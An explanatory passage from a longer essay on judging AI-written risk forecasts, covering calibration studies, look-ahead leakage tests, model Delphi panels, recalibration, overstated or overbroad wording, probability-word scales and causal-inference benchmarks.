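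Calibration can't be measured from yes-or-no answers, because a model's output is "yes" whether it rates an event 55% or 100% likely. An answer that never changes also can't distinguish a month when fighting escalates from a quiet one, and this failure isn't visible in some scores. Nemkova used one such score, F1, which combines the share of escalations that a model predicts with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the neglected conflicts, Llama answered "yes" every time and scored 0.403, while a simple statistical model whose answers varied scored 0.400.

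Across all 660 cases, the statistical model did better than both language models, with an F1 of 0.402 against 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. But it used recent figures on deaths, which the language models didn't have. When Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. Those counts came from earlier months and left out deaths, so the comparison was still uneven. The study is good evidence that two older models answered largely from a country's reputation when they had little other information, but weak evidence about a current agent that reads the news before answering.

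### Tests with better results

LLM-SoccerArena, the football test described in the last section, produced more favourable results. Schröder and colleagues collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, before the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and separately rated their overall confidence. They forecast every match with and without web search.

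With three possible results, the researchers add up the squared errors for all three, so the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. A day before the match, the models averaged 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. Two hours before kick-off, the best model with search scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. Some of that model's success may be luck, since it was the best of seven models with similar scores.

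To test calibration, Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities and compared them with the match results. They found some deviations but no consistent bias. Averaging probably hid little opposite error between models, because their forecasts were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.943. The small number of matches is a more serious limit. If 30 matches each have a 60% favourite, the share of favourites that win can easily be 9 points above or below 60% by chance, so mild overconfidence could have gone unnoticed.

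More confident forecasts were more accurate on average. The researchers ranked forecasts by confidence separately for each model and set of conditions, because models use the scale differently. From the least to the most confident group, the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the forecast's most likely result occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. The models may just have been more confident about one-sided matches. Their confidence would still help a reader decide which forecasts to rely on, but a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

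Specialised systems nearly tie with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which is also encouraging. But the index behind this result reflects overall accuracy, and Nel notes that ForecastBench emphasises accuracy more than calibration. A system can improve its score by getting better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, even if its probabilities are still too extreme.

Human crowds still did far better than models in a test by Dai and colleagues. The test used 1,614 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which closed between August 2025 and January 2026. The crowd's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.061. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.146, and three open models scored between 0.157 and 0.185. The models' calibration errors were 10 to 16 points, and their forecasts were generally too extreme. However, the crowd had an advantage because people could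 follow the news, while Dai and colleagues describe no search tool for the models. For Polymarket, the researchers built the crowd's forecast from prices over a period of trading, which could reflect news that the models never saw. The models tested are also all old now.

### Why the results differ

Football matches are hard to predict, but forecasts of them are fairly easy to calibrate, because thousands of earlier matches show how often favourites lose and the possible results are always the same. The Kalshi questions ranged from elections to which words a speaker would use, and past cases are harder to find for many of them. Subject alone does not explain the difference, though, because sport was the worst category for three of the four Claude models in the Polymarket study. Results for a single subject can also be unstable. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored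 0.102 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

The football experiment suggests that search helps only modestly. The same models' scores improved by 0.023 on the same matches when they could search, though they did not always use the tool. Part of the gain may have come from bookmakers' odds, since the models' written reasons mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often with search. Odds are ready-made probabilities from people who lose money when they are wrong, and a model assessing an unusual cyberattack has none to copy.

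Newer models are not always better calibrated or more accurate. The football test used the newest models, which may explain some of its better results. But Li and colleagues found no significant improvement from newer or more expensive Claude models, and Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. Among the weaker Qwen models, larger ones did better. None of these studies tested both old and new generations on the same football matches, so the effect of the generation can't be separated from the effect of the questions. Developers have since released newer models, to which these scores may not apply.

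The way researchers ask for the number probably accounts for much of the gap between KalshiBench and the rest. In KalshiBench, the number seems to have meant different things in different models' answers. Harmless changes in wording matter much less. Schröder and colleagues asked for the most likely score first in half of their prompts and for probabilities first in the other half, and the Brier scores differed by 0.0008, which is well within chance.

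Stated confidence may also be informative only in some settings. Dai and colleagues found that, contrary to the football result, lower confidence did not generally go with larger errors on their mixed questions. The variation between repeated answers was a better guide to the size of the errors. To find out whether a model's confidence is informative about debt crises, a user has to test it on debt crises, or at least on something similar.

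These studies suggest that language models are overconfident by very roughly 5 to 15 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about mixed subjects, answered without search. An 85% forecast given without an explanation is therefore suspect. If the right figure was 20%, the error would need some other explanation, such as counting the same evidence three times.

### Outcomes the model already knows

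Tests on past events are quick because the outcomes are already available. But a model's training data may include those outcomes, a problem called look-ahead leakage, which can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability and gives every event the base rate, for a Brier score of 0.24. If it has memorised the outcomes of one in five questions and answers those perfectly, its average falls to 0.192. This gives it an apparent skill of 0.20, which won't carry over to questions about next year.

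To avoid testing a model on outcomes that were in its training data, evaluators usually use only questions that closed after that data ended, but the end date is often uncertain. In the Polymarket study, the later period began on 30 June 2025. According to the dates Li and colleagues list, the training data of three of the four Claude models ran past that point, in one case until January 2026.

The models could have read about the outcomes of questions from before 2025, but there is little sign that this helped them much. Claude Opus had a skill of about 0.11 on those questions and about 0.10 on later ones. The Claude models did better on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third before 2025, but worse in the later period. They may have remembered famous outcomes and had to forecast the rest, although popular questions may also have changed in other ways.

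A researcher can also tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a way to check whether the model does so. One prompt forbids any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the statistics in the prompt. It gives the current date as 15 May 2005, lists the American interest rate, growth and inflation at that time, and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt contains the same statistics and restriction but sets the date in 2030. The researchers run each prompt many times and compare the two sets of answers. If the model ignores what it learned after 15 May 2002, changing the current date in the prompt should make no difference.

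None of the tested models passed. Reading a model's rationale is a poor substitute for the test, as an answer from Kimi-K2 shows. Kimi-K2 wrote that it was using only information from before the cutoff, reasoned from how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s, and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which was the actual rate. One correct answer could be a coincidence. A shift between the two dates shows that the instruction failed, so an accuracy score that depends on the instruction is unreliable, but the shift does not prove that a model recalled the exact figure.

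Eliseev and Seleznev propose a second test for models that pass the first. It moves the knowledge cutoff up to the date of the forecast and again compares the real date with a fake one. A difference would show that the model benefits from knowing the background to a period, such as what officials were saying at the time, even if it does not know the outcome. In that case, its forecasts may get worse after its release as its background knowledge goes out of date.

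Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, look for a different sign of memorisation. They estimate how familiar a text is to a model from the probabilities the model gives to its words. They use only the least likely fifth of the tokens, because common words are easy to predict in any text. If even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably seen the text or something close to it. They then check whether forecasts are more accurate when the text is more familiar, since real forecasting ability should not depend on familiarity.

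The researchers tested this by having Llama-3.3 predict share prices from news headlines. One headline from 28 July 2020 reported that Kodak had won a government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day's news reported that its shares had risen by 318%, so a model trained on both articles could recall the rise instead of forecasting it. A typical increase in the model's prediction went with a next-day return that was 0.197 percentage points higher. When the text was also more familiar to the model by a similar step, the return was a further 0.077 points higher. The researchers repeated the test with an older model, Llama-2, on news from after its release, and the effect of familiarity was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but the method works only with models whose token probabilities a user can read.

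Search tools can also leak outcomes by returning pages written after the event, so Liptay and colleagues gave their agents a frozen archive. The safest design is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as Schröder and colleagues did. The drawback is having to wait for the results, which took a few weeks for their 104 matches and would take a year for twelve-month debt forecasts.

### Risks with no outcome to check

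Some estimates cannot be checked against a single outcome. The chance that an attacker with certain skills would break into a certain kind of hospital is a rate under assumed conditions, so one attack would provide little evidence about it. Organisations often ask experts instead, using the Delphi method, in which experts separately give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and then revise their estimates.

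Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with copies of a language model. Five copies each had a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and another copy wrote the summaries. The researchers first tested the method on the known success rates of AI agents at three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others, in a single round. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points.

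These are good results, but seeing the other agents' scores helped the panels a lot. On one of the three sets, their largest errors came when the hidden agent had beaten every agent they could see. The ranges around the estimates were also much too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

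Lorenz and Fritz then compared the panels with human experts on questions whose answers nobody can check. In one study, two groups of experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points on average, and Claude's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

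Comparing GPT-5.1's estimates with experts' estimates doesn't show whether it is as good as an expert, because the experts may be wrong too. If two groups differ by 16.6 points on average, at least one of them must be wrong by 8 points or more on average, and nobody knows which. For example, if experts put the success rate of an attack at 40% and the true rate is 20%, a model that also estimates 40% matches them perfectly but is 20 points too high. Models are also trained on what experts write, so they can repeat the experts' mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence and point out that disagreement doesn't prove a model wrong.

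Disagreements between the model and human panels sometimes revealed a misunderstanding of the question. In a study of ransomware, both model panels gave ransom figures far below the human ones. Their briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. Most of the model panellists multiplied the two to get an average over all victims, but the question was only about victims who paid. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's figures came within 6% of the human median. No such misunderstanding explained a gap on sea-level rise, where the model panels expected melting ice sheets to add about 65 millimetres by 2050 under high warming and the human experts expected 120.

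Agreement within a panel is also poor evidence of certainty. On the ransomware questions, estimates from the same model playing different roles started 2.4 points apart on average and ended 0.5 points apart after the model read a summary of the panel's arguments. The summary contained no new evidence about attacks. Estimates from different models playing the same role stayed more than 4 points apart. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and the differences between models.

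### Correcting the 85%

A user who knows how a model's earlier forecasts turned out can correct its new ones without access to the model's internal workings. This is called recalibration. Suppose an analyst has used the same prompt to get 200 forecasts from a model on similar questions, and the outcomes are now known. The model gave 40 of the events a probability between 80% and 90%, and 24 of those happened. The simplest correction is to read a new forecast of 85% as 24/40, or 60%.

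A smoother method uses all 200 forecasts. It turns each probability into odds and applies the formula

corrected odds = k × (stated odds)^b.

The analyst uses a computer to find the values of k and b that best fit the outcomes. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, and k moves all the forecasts up or down. Suppose the best fit is b = 0.5 and k = 0.63. A probability of 85% means odds of 5.67 to 1. Because b is 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the odds, which is 2.38, and multiplies it by 0.63. This gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. The same formula turns 95% into 73%, and 5% into 13%. The analyst should fit the formula on the older forecasts and test it on the newer ones, because testing it on the forecasts used to fit it would tend to overstate how well it works.

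Dai and colleagues tested Platt scaling, a similar two-number method. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 10.4 points to 3.4 and improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. It could not make the model better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, because it moves every forecast of 85%, for example, to the same new number.

For the model Qwen3-32B, the same method, fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, cut the calibration error from 11.1 points to 7.9 on new questions from those sites but raised it from 9.7 to 14.8 on questions from Kalshi. This is probably because the correction also reflects how often events happened in the questions it was fitted on. Dai and colleagues' own method trains a small language model to read the question as well as the forecast, and it lowered the error on the Kalshi questions to 5.9 points.

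This is a problem for the invented assessment. If half of the events in the analyst's 200 forecasts happened, but only one in five countries like this one has a debt crisis, 60% may still be too high. Past forecasts about defaults would be a better basis, but there may be very few. If only ten of them gave a probability near 85%, and six of those ten events happened, the best estimate is still 60%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83%. If 24 out of 40 happened, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. Even these intervals are too narrow if the cases are related. Debt crises often are, because a rise in interest rates or a fall in commodity prices can affect many countries at once.

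A correction also applies only to the model and setup it was based on. When the developer replaces the model, or the analyst adds a search tool or rewrites the prompt, the old forecasts no longer show how often events given an 85% probability happen. If the new model is better calibrated, the old correction will make its forecasts underconfident. The analyst has to collect new outcomes before trusting the correction again, and if the questions take twelve months to resolve, the model may be replaced before those outcomes are known.

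Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to correct. Suppose a model gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of default and the true chance is 4%. Even if the cases are unrelated, there is about a 23% chance that two or fewer countries will default, which would make the model look accurate or even too pessimistic. Stating 2% instead of 4% also worsens the Brier score by an average of only 0.02² = 0.0004. An insurer that set its prices using the 2% figure would face expected losses twice as large as planned.

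## Comparing the strength of the wording with the evidence

Correcting the 85% to 60% leaves the phrase "an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling" in the sentence beside it, and a reader in a hurry may remember that phrase better than the percentage.

Wording can exceed the evidence in several ways. *Saying More Than They Know* illustrates three of them in one sentence, which its author, Asim Bakhshi, wrote to exaggerate a finding about lost sleep and memory. The sentence claims certainty by opening with "Without question". It adds emphasis but no evidence by listing three harms, each worse than the last, and calling the consequences "nothing short of profound". It also extends the damage to every kind of thinking, while Bakhshi's sober version of the claim covers only one kind of memory.

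A reader can check certainty, emphasis and breadth separately. The first check is to compare the certainty words with the model's probability, the second is to delete the emphatic words and see whether any information is lost, and the third is to compare the breadth of the claim with that of its source.

### Certainty words and the model's probability

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether GPT-4's wording is more assertive when the model is more certain. The researchers used a set of 12,800 American political statements already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-4 judged whether statements were true, explained its judgements and scored its certainty, and the researchers adjusted these scores with Platt scaling. To measure how assertive the explanations sounded, they had 14 people rate the assertiveness of 800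 other texts from 0 to 10, then trained GPT-4o to imitate the ratings.

The correlation between GPT-4's assertiveness and certainty scores was only 0.3. The certainty scores varied widely, but most of the assertiveness scores were near the middle of the scale. GPT-4 wrote in much the same tone whether its certainty score was high or low, so readers could infer little about that score from the tone.

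The researchers then asked 467 Americans to rate four explanations each. The participants' ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic measure, but in this sample the correlation between the automatic measure and GPT-4's certainty was only 0.05. It was lower partly because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation in a weaker and a stronger version, while the certainty score still belonged to the original judgement. Among the explanations of medium assertiveness, the correlation was 0.14.

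The certainty score may also have the ambiguity that distorted Nel's results, because the paper's calibration chart defines it as the probability that the statement is true. The paper cites an explanation with fairly assertive wording and a score of 3% as a mismatch, but GPT-4 may have been almost sure that the statement was false. If the main comparison used this score, the link between tone and certainty could look weaker than it is.

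Ghafouri and colleagues point out that they tested whether assertiveness rises and falls with certainty, not whether it is too high overall. A model could pass their test and still sound too assertive in every answer. It is safer for a reader to ask for the probability than to infer it from the tone.

### Emphasis and empty hedges

Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models. The expert texts came from outlets such as *Aeon*, *The New Yorker* and the Cato Institute, and the non-expert texts from Medium and *Real Life* magazine. All the human texts appeared before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model texts. Each prompt posed a question based on one of the expert texts and asked for about 1,500 words that took a clear position, acknowledged a counterargument and engaged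 honestly with uncertainty.

He classified the features of each text at three levels. The first covers ten rhetorical devices, including groups of three parallel phrases (tricolon), rhetorical questions (erotema) and lists that rise in intensity (auxesis). The second covers how a writer signals certainty or doubt. The third covers the shape of the whole argument, such as whether it ends with a firm conclusion or an open question.

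His most useful distinction, at the middle level, is between genuine markers and performed hesitancy. A genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or limits its strength, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". Performed hesitancy sounds modest without specifying a doubt, as in "deeply nuanced" or "it depends on how one defines causation".

The table gives the averages. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If the values follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen model text will have a higher value than a randomly chosen expert text about 75% of the time.

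| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models | Effect size, experts and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 | 0.95 |
| Rhetorical questions, per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 | 0.73 |
| Performed hesitancy, per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.72 |
| Genuine markers, per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 | not given |
| Evenness of devices across the text, 0 to 1 | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.753 | 0.74 |
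| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.68 |

The models used nearly twice as many groups of three as the experts, but their texts were longer, at about 105 sentences compared with 93, so the ratio per sentence is closer to 1.7. The models also spread their rhetorical devices more evenly. Bakhshi interprets this as habit, because he expects a skilled writer to save them for the points that need force. The models' rate of performed hesitancy was twice that of either human group.

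Form-meaning divergence, in the last row, is meant to combine these features into one measure of how far rhetoric exceeds evidence:

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1).

Suppose a text of 100 sentences has 20 devices, 6 cases of performed hesitancy and 28 genuine markers. Its score is 0.20 × 0.06 / 1.28 = 0.009. Doubling the performed hesitancy doubles the score. Removing every genuine marker raises the score only from 0.009 to 0.012, because the denominator cannot fall below 1. Removing all the performed hesitancy reduces it to zero, however many devices remain.

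The formula can therefore miss overstatement in a risk assessment. "The country faces an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling" contains no hedge, so an assessment written entirely like this would score zero. Bakhshi counts "certainly" and "clearly" as genuine markers, as well as "possibly" and "perhaps", so replacing "perhaps" with "certainly" would leave the score unchanged. The models' higher average probably reflects added hesitancy more than added emphasis, since their hesitancy doubled and their score rose by a factor of 1.9. The separate counts are more informative than the combined score.

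Adding more hedges doesn't correct inflated wording. An assessment can describe the debt outlook as "complex and multifaceted" and then announce a catastrophe, and the claim of catastrophe is just as strong as before. A specific assumption, such as "this forecast assumes that the IMF makes its March payment on time", is more useful because readers learn what could make the forecast wrong and when to check. The models also ended 24% of their texts by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for the experts. Some questions really are open, but Bakhshi suspects that the models had learned "remains an open question" as a standard ending.

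These results apply to risk assessments only by analogy. The texts were essays, and the human-written ones were mostly for magazines and websites, where style matters more than in a bank's country report. Bakhshi used a language model to annotate the texts at scale, but did not formally check its labels against those of human annotators. He found no significant differences between the four models and concludes that the pattern is general, but with only 12 to 31 texts per model, he could have missed moderate differences.

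The prompts also complicate the comparison, because they gave the models instructions that the human writers didn't have. The instruction to take a clear position may have discouraged rhetorical questions, as Bakhshi partly concedes. He thinks the instruction to be honest about uncertainty reduced performed hesitancy, which would make his figures too low. But that instruction could just as easily have increased it, because a model that must show uncertainty may add phrases that only sound uncertain.

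*LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses more relevant texts but has weaker measurements. It collected 240 model answers to decision problems, such as whether to engage or withdraw from an approaching ship, and human raters scored them from 1 to 5. The average scores were above 3.4 for plausibility and for usefulness as a guide to action, but only 2.43 for showing assumptions, sources or reasoning. However, agreement between the raters was low, ranging from 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

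### Claims broader than their source

A model can also inflate a claim without using strong words. Suppose a central bank reports that three of the five lenders it surveyed cut their lending in June. If the model writes "Banks are cutting lending", the wording is just as calm, but the claim covers banks in general and leaves out the date.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether ten models had broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized. Most of the 4,900 summaries were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or a word like "some", used the present tense where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied, or recommended an action.

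One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

The next table shows how often conclusions were broad in 100 medical abstracts and in the newer models' summaries of them. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

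| Text | Simple prompt | "No inaccuracies" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, and it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across all the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at 0.7, a typical value, but many chatbots don't let users change the temperature.

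The researchers recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The recommendation is less well supported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its result was 40%, almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly. The two results fell just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists, so the models might compare more favourably with university press officers.

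The test measures whether a model is faithful to a text, but the text may itself be exaggerated. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a trial look more successful than its data justify. If an abstract contains spin, a model that repeats it exactly passes the test. Someone reviewing a risk assessment therefore has to check both that the model has repeated the source correctly and that the source's evidence supports its conclusion.

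All ten models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research on microbes and cancer with no invented or distorted findings in 75 cases. A model that distorts 4% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of making no such errors in 75 cases. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven, some of which affected its judgement of how strong a paper's evidence was. However, answering specific questions about a paper leaves less room for broad claims than writing a free summary does.

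*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret broad claims. The study worded each of 18 findings in three ways: as a flat general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge. The models and 432 people then rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was. The models rated the flat statements as broader and more credible than the people did, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. This may help explain why models turn careful findings into flat statements, and it suggests that a model asked to find overbroad claims may miss some. Neither 2026 study repeated the earlier summarising test.

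### What the wording does to readers

In the same experiment, laypeople judged the flat statements to be broader and more credible than most scientists did. An expert who reads "banks are cutting lending" may infer its limits from experience, while a minister may take it to mean nearly all banks.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how explanations affect trust in a model's answers. The 301 participants read a model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's own probability for each answer from its token probabilities, but did not show it to participants. Many of the questions came from specialist exams, so most participants had to rely on the explanation.

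People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. The researchers then tested explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the opening words matched the model's token probability, expressing doubt when that probability was low, people's estimates became better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

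The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to chatbots that do better on easier questions would expect too much. The models were also early, and the participants were not professional analysts. These limitations explain the effect of length less easily, because the study compared explanations of different lengths. Seven paragraphs on why the Argentine peso would fall could have persuaded a reader more than two, even if the extra five had contained nothing new.

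### Checking a sentence

These findings suggest listing every claim in the assessment alongside the evidence offered for it and the countries, period and number of cases that evidence covers. Any claim without evidence needs a source or has to be removed. Words such as "drives" or "triggers" make a claim causal, and the causal link needs its own evidence.

The next step is to compare the certainty words with the probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues review studies of how people interpret such words. These studies find consistent patterns across large groups, but individuals interpret the words differently, so a writer needs a published scale. The US Director of National Intelligence provides one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which American intelligence analysts must follow.

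| Probability | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

It is best to get the number first and then choose the phrase from the table, because a model that produces both can produce a phrase that doesn't match the number. The number should stay in the text, since "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80% and not every reader will have seen the scale. The directive also bars analysts from stating a probability and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence. Readers could take "We have high confidence that a default is likely" to mean that a default is very likely.

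A final check is to delete each intensifier and see whether any information is lost. Bakhshi quotes a model's report that lists six uses of algorithms and ends with the claim that they raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Deleting the adjectives leaves the same claim, that algorithms raise questions about equity.

To apply this to "The country faces an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling", suppose that the country defaulted in 1998, when its economy shrank by 3%, and in 2011, when it shrank by 4%. Suppose also that the model's corrected answers on the four-level scale that replaced "9 out of 10" are a 40% chance of no default, 20% for a default with little or no recession, 25% for a default with a fall in output of 2% to 5%, and 15% for a default with a larger fall.

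"Faces" presents the event as settled, but the probabilities of the three default levels add up to 60%, so the right word is "likely". "Unprecedented" is wrong because there were two earlier defaults. "Unravelling" suggests that many things are failing at once, and the assessment would have to list them.

"Catastrophic" is harder to check against the evidence because it has no fixed threshold. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish words with several separate meanings from words with one meaning and unclear boundaries. "Catastrophic" fits both descriptions, since it could refer to lost output or lost lives, and nobody can say exactly how large a loss qualifies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model picks one meaning without saying so, it makes a decision that accountable people should make and others should be able to contest. Their argument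 is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it supports having the analyst set the threshold before the model writes anything. If the analyst counts only a fall of more than 5% as catastrophic, the model's own probability for that outcome is 15%, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale, yet the original sentence presented it as a fact.

A corrected version could read:

> The government is likely to default on its foreign-currency bonds by 31 October 2027 (60%), as it did in 1998 and 2011. There is a 15% chance that it will default in a year when the economy shrinks by more than 5%, a deeper recession than in either earlier default.

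### When strong words are justified

This kind of editing can hide a real danger. "Very unlikely" is the directive's correct label for 15%, but a finance minister who reads only those words might ignore a one-in-seven chance of a severe recession. Models can also be too cautious. In the summarising study, Claude 2 with the simple prompt broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its total of 105 broad conclusions looked almost perfect beside the 108 in the original abstracts. A summary can weaken a warning in the same way, by narrowing a finding about a whole banking system to one about the banks in a sample.

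Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are often legitimate. Science depends on generalising from samples, and people reading about a drug want to know whether it works now, for patients like them. Broad claims and strong words both need enough evidence. If a fall in output really were the largest since records began, deleting "unprecedented" would remove a fact, so the word would pass the deletion test. Giving the size of the fall and the date of the previous record would be better still. A program that softened every strong word would wrongly weaken claims like this one, and so would an instruction to the model to sound cautious. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the wording that helped readers was confident when the model's probability was high.

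Stating probability and severity separately also protects a warning about an unlikely disaster from being dismissed. The corrected text above gives both the 15% probability and the severity of the recession, so "very unlikely" doesn't appear on its own. The call to act can be forceful too, but it depends on costs as well as probability. If a standby credit line costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of losses in the severe case, a 15% chance of that case makes the line worth $300 million on average. "Arrange the credit line now" is then justified, even though the disaster will probably not happen.

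## Checking which way cause and effect run

The invented assessment also gives a cause for the danger: "The IMF programme is driving the crisis." A higher default rate among countries with IMF programmes would fit that claim, but it would fit the reverse equally well, that the crisis led to the programme, because governments usually turn to the IMF when they are already in trouble.

### Why a correlation has no direction

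If A and B tend to occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. The correlation of A with B equals the correlation of B with A, so it cannot show which of these is true.

A third variable sometimes helps to show the direction. If A and C are unrelated to each other but both are correlated with B, and no hidden variable is at work, then A and C must both be causes of B. The direction remains unclear if A and C are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of B. A may then affect C through B, C may affect A through B, or B may cause both, and the data would look the same under all three explanations.

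Another difficulty is that written sources often mention events out of order. A news report might begin "The IMF approved a loan on Tuesday, after a year in which the country's reserves halved". The loan appears first in the sentence, although the reserves fell before it was approved.

Different causal errors also need different corrections. Blaming the programme for a crisis that came first reverses cause and effect, and dates can expose the mistake. Blaming foreign speculators without any evidence about them invents a cause, and the claim needs a source or has to be removed. Claiming that rising unemployment is pushing the government towards default, when a downturn is causing both, ignores a common cause. Dates may not reveal that error, but comparing countries in similar downturns might.

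The "reversal curse" is a failure to recall facts, which is different from confusing cause and effect. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A". For example, a model that learned in training that a certain economist is the finance minister may be unable to say who the finance minister is.

### Inferring causes from correlations alone

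*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test designed to separate causal reasoning from remembered facts. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables with names like A and B, lists which of them are correlated or independent, and proposes a causal claim, such as "A directly causes B". The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. A program generated the diagrams and the answers to more than 200,000 questions.

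With two variables, none of the 12 claims is valid. With three variables, 3 of the 90 claims are valid, all from the pattern in which two unrelated variables share an effect. Most of the test uses five or six variables, where more claims are valid but working out which ones takes many steps.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, none of them current, and scored them by F1, which here combines the share of valid claims that a model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are valid. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 29.08 and random guessing scored 20.38. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because accepting every claim scores higher. GPT-3 Curie, an older model, did that and scored 26.43, less than 3 points below GPT-4. About four in five of the claims GPT-4 accepted were invalid.

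Extra training on the test's own questions raised the best model's score to 94.74. Rewording the claims lowered its score to 55.45. Keeping the original wording but reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, lowered it to 67.87. The model had learned more about how the questions looked than about causes.

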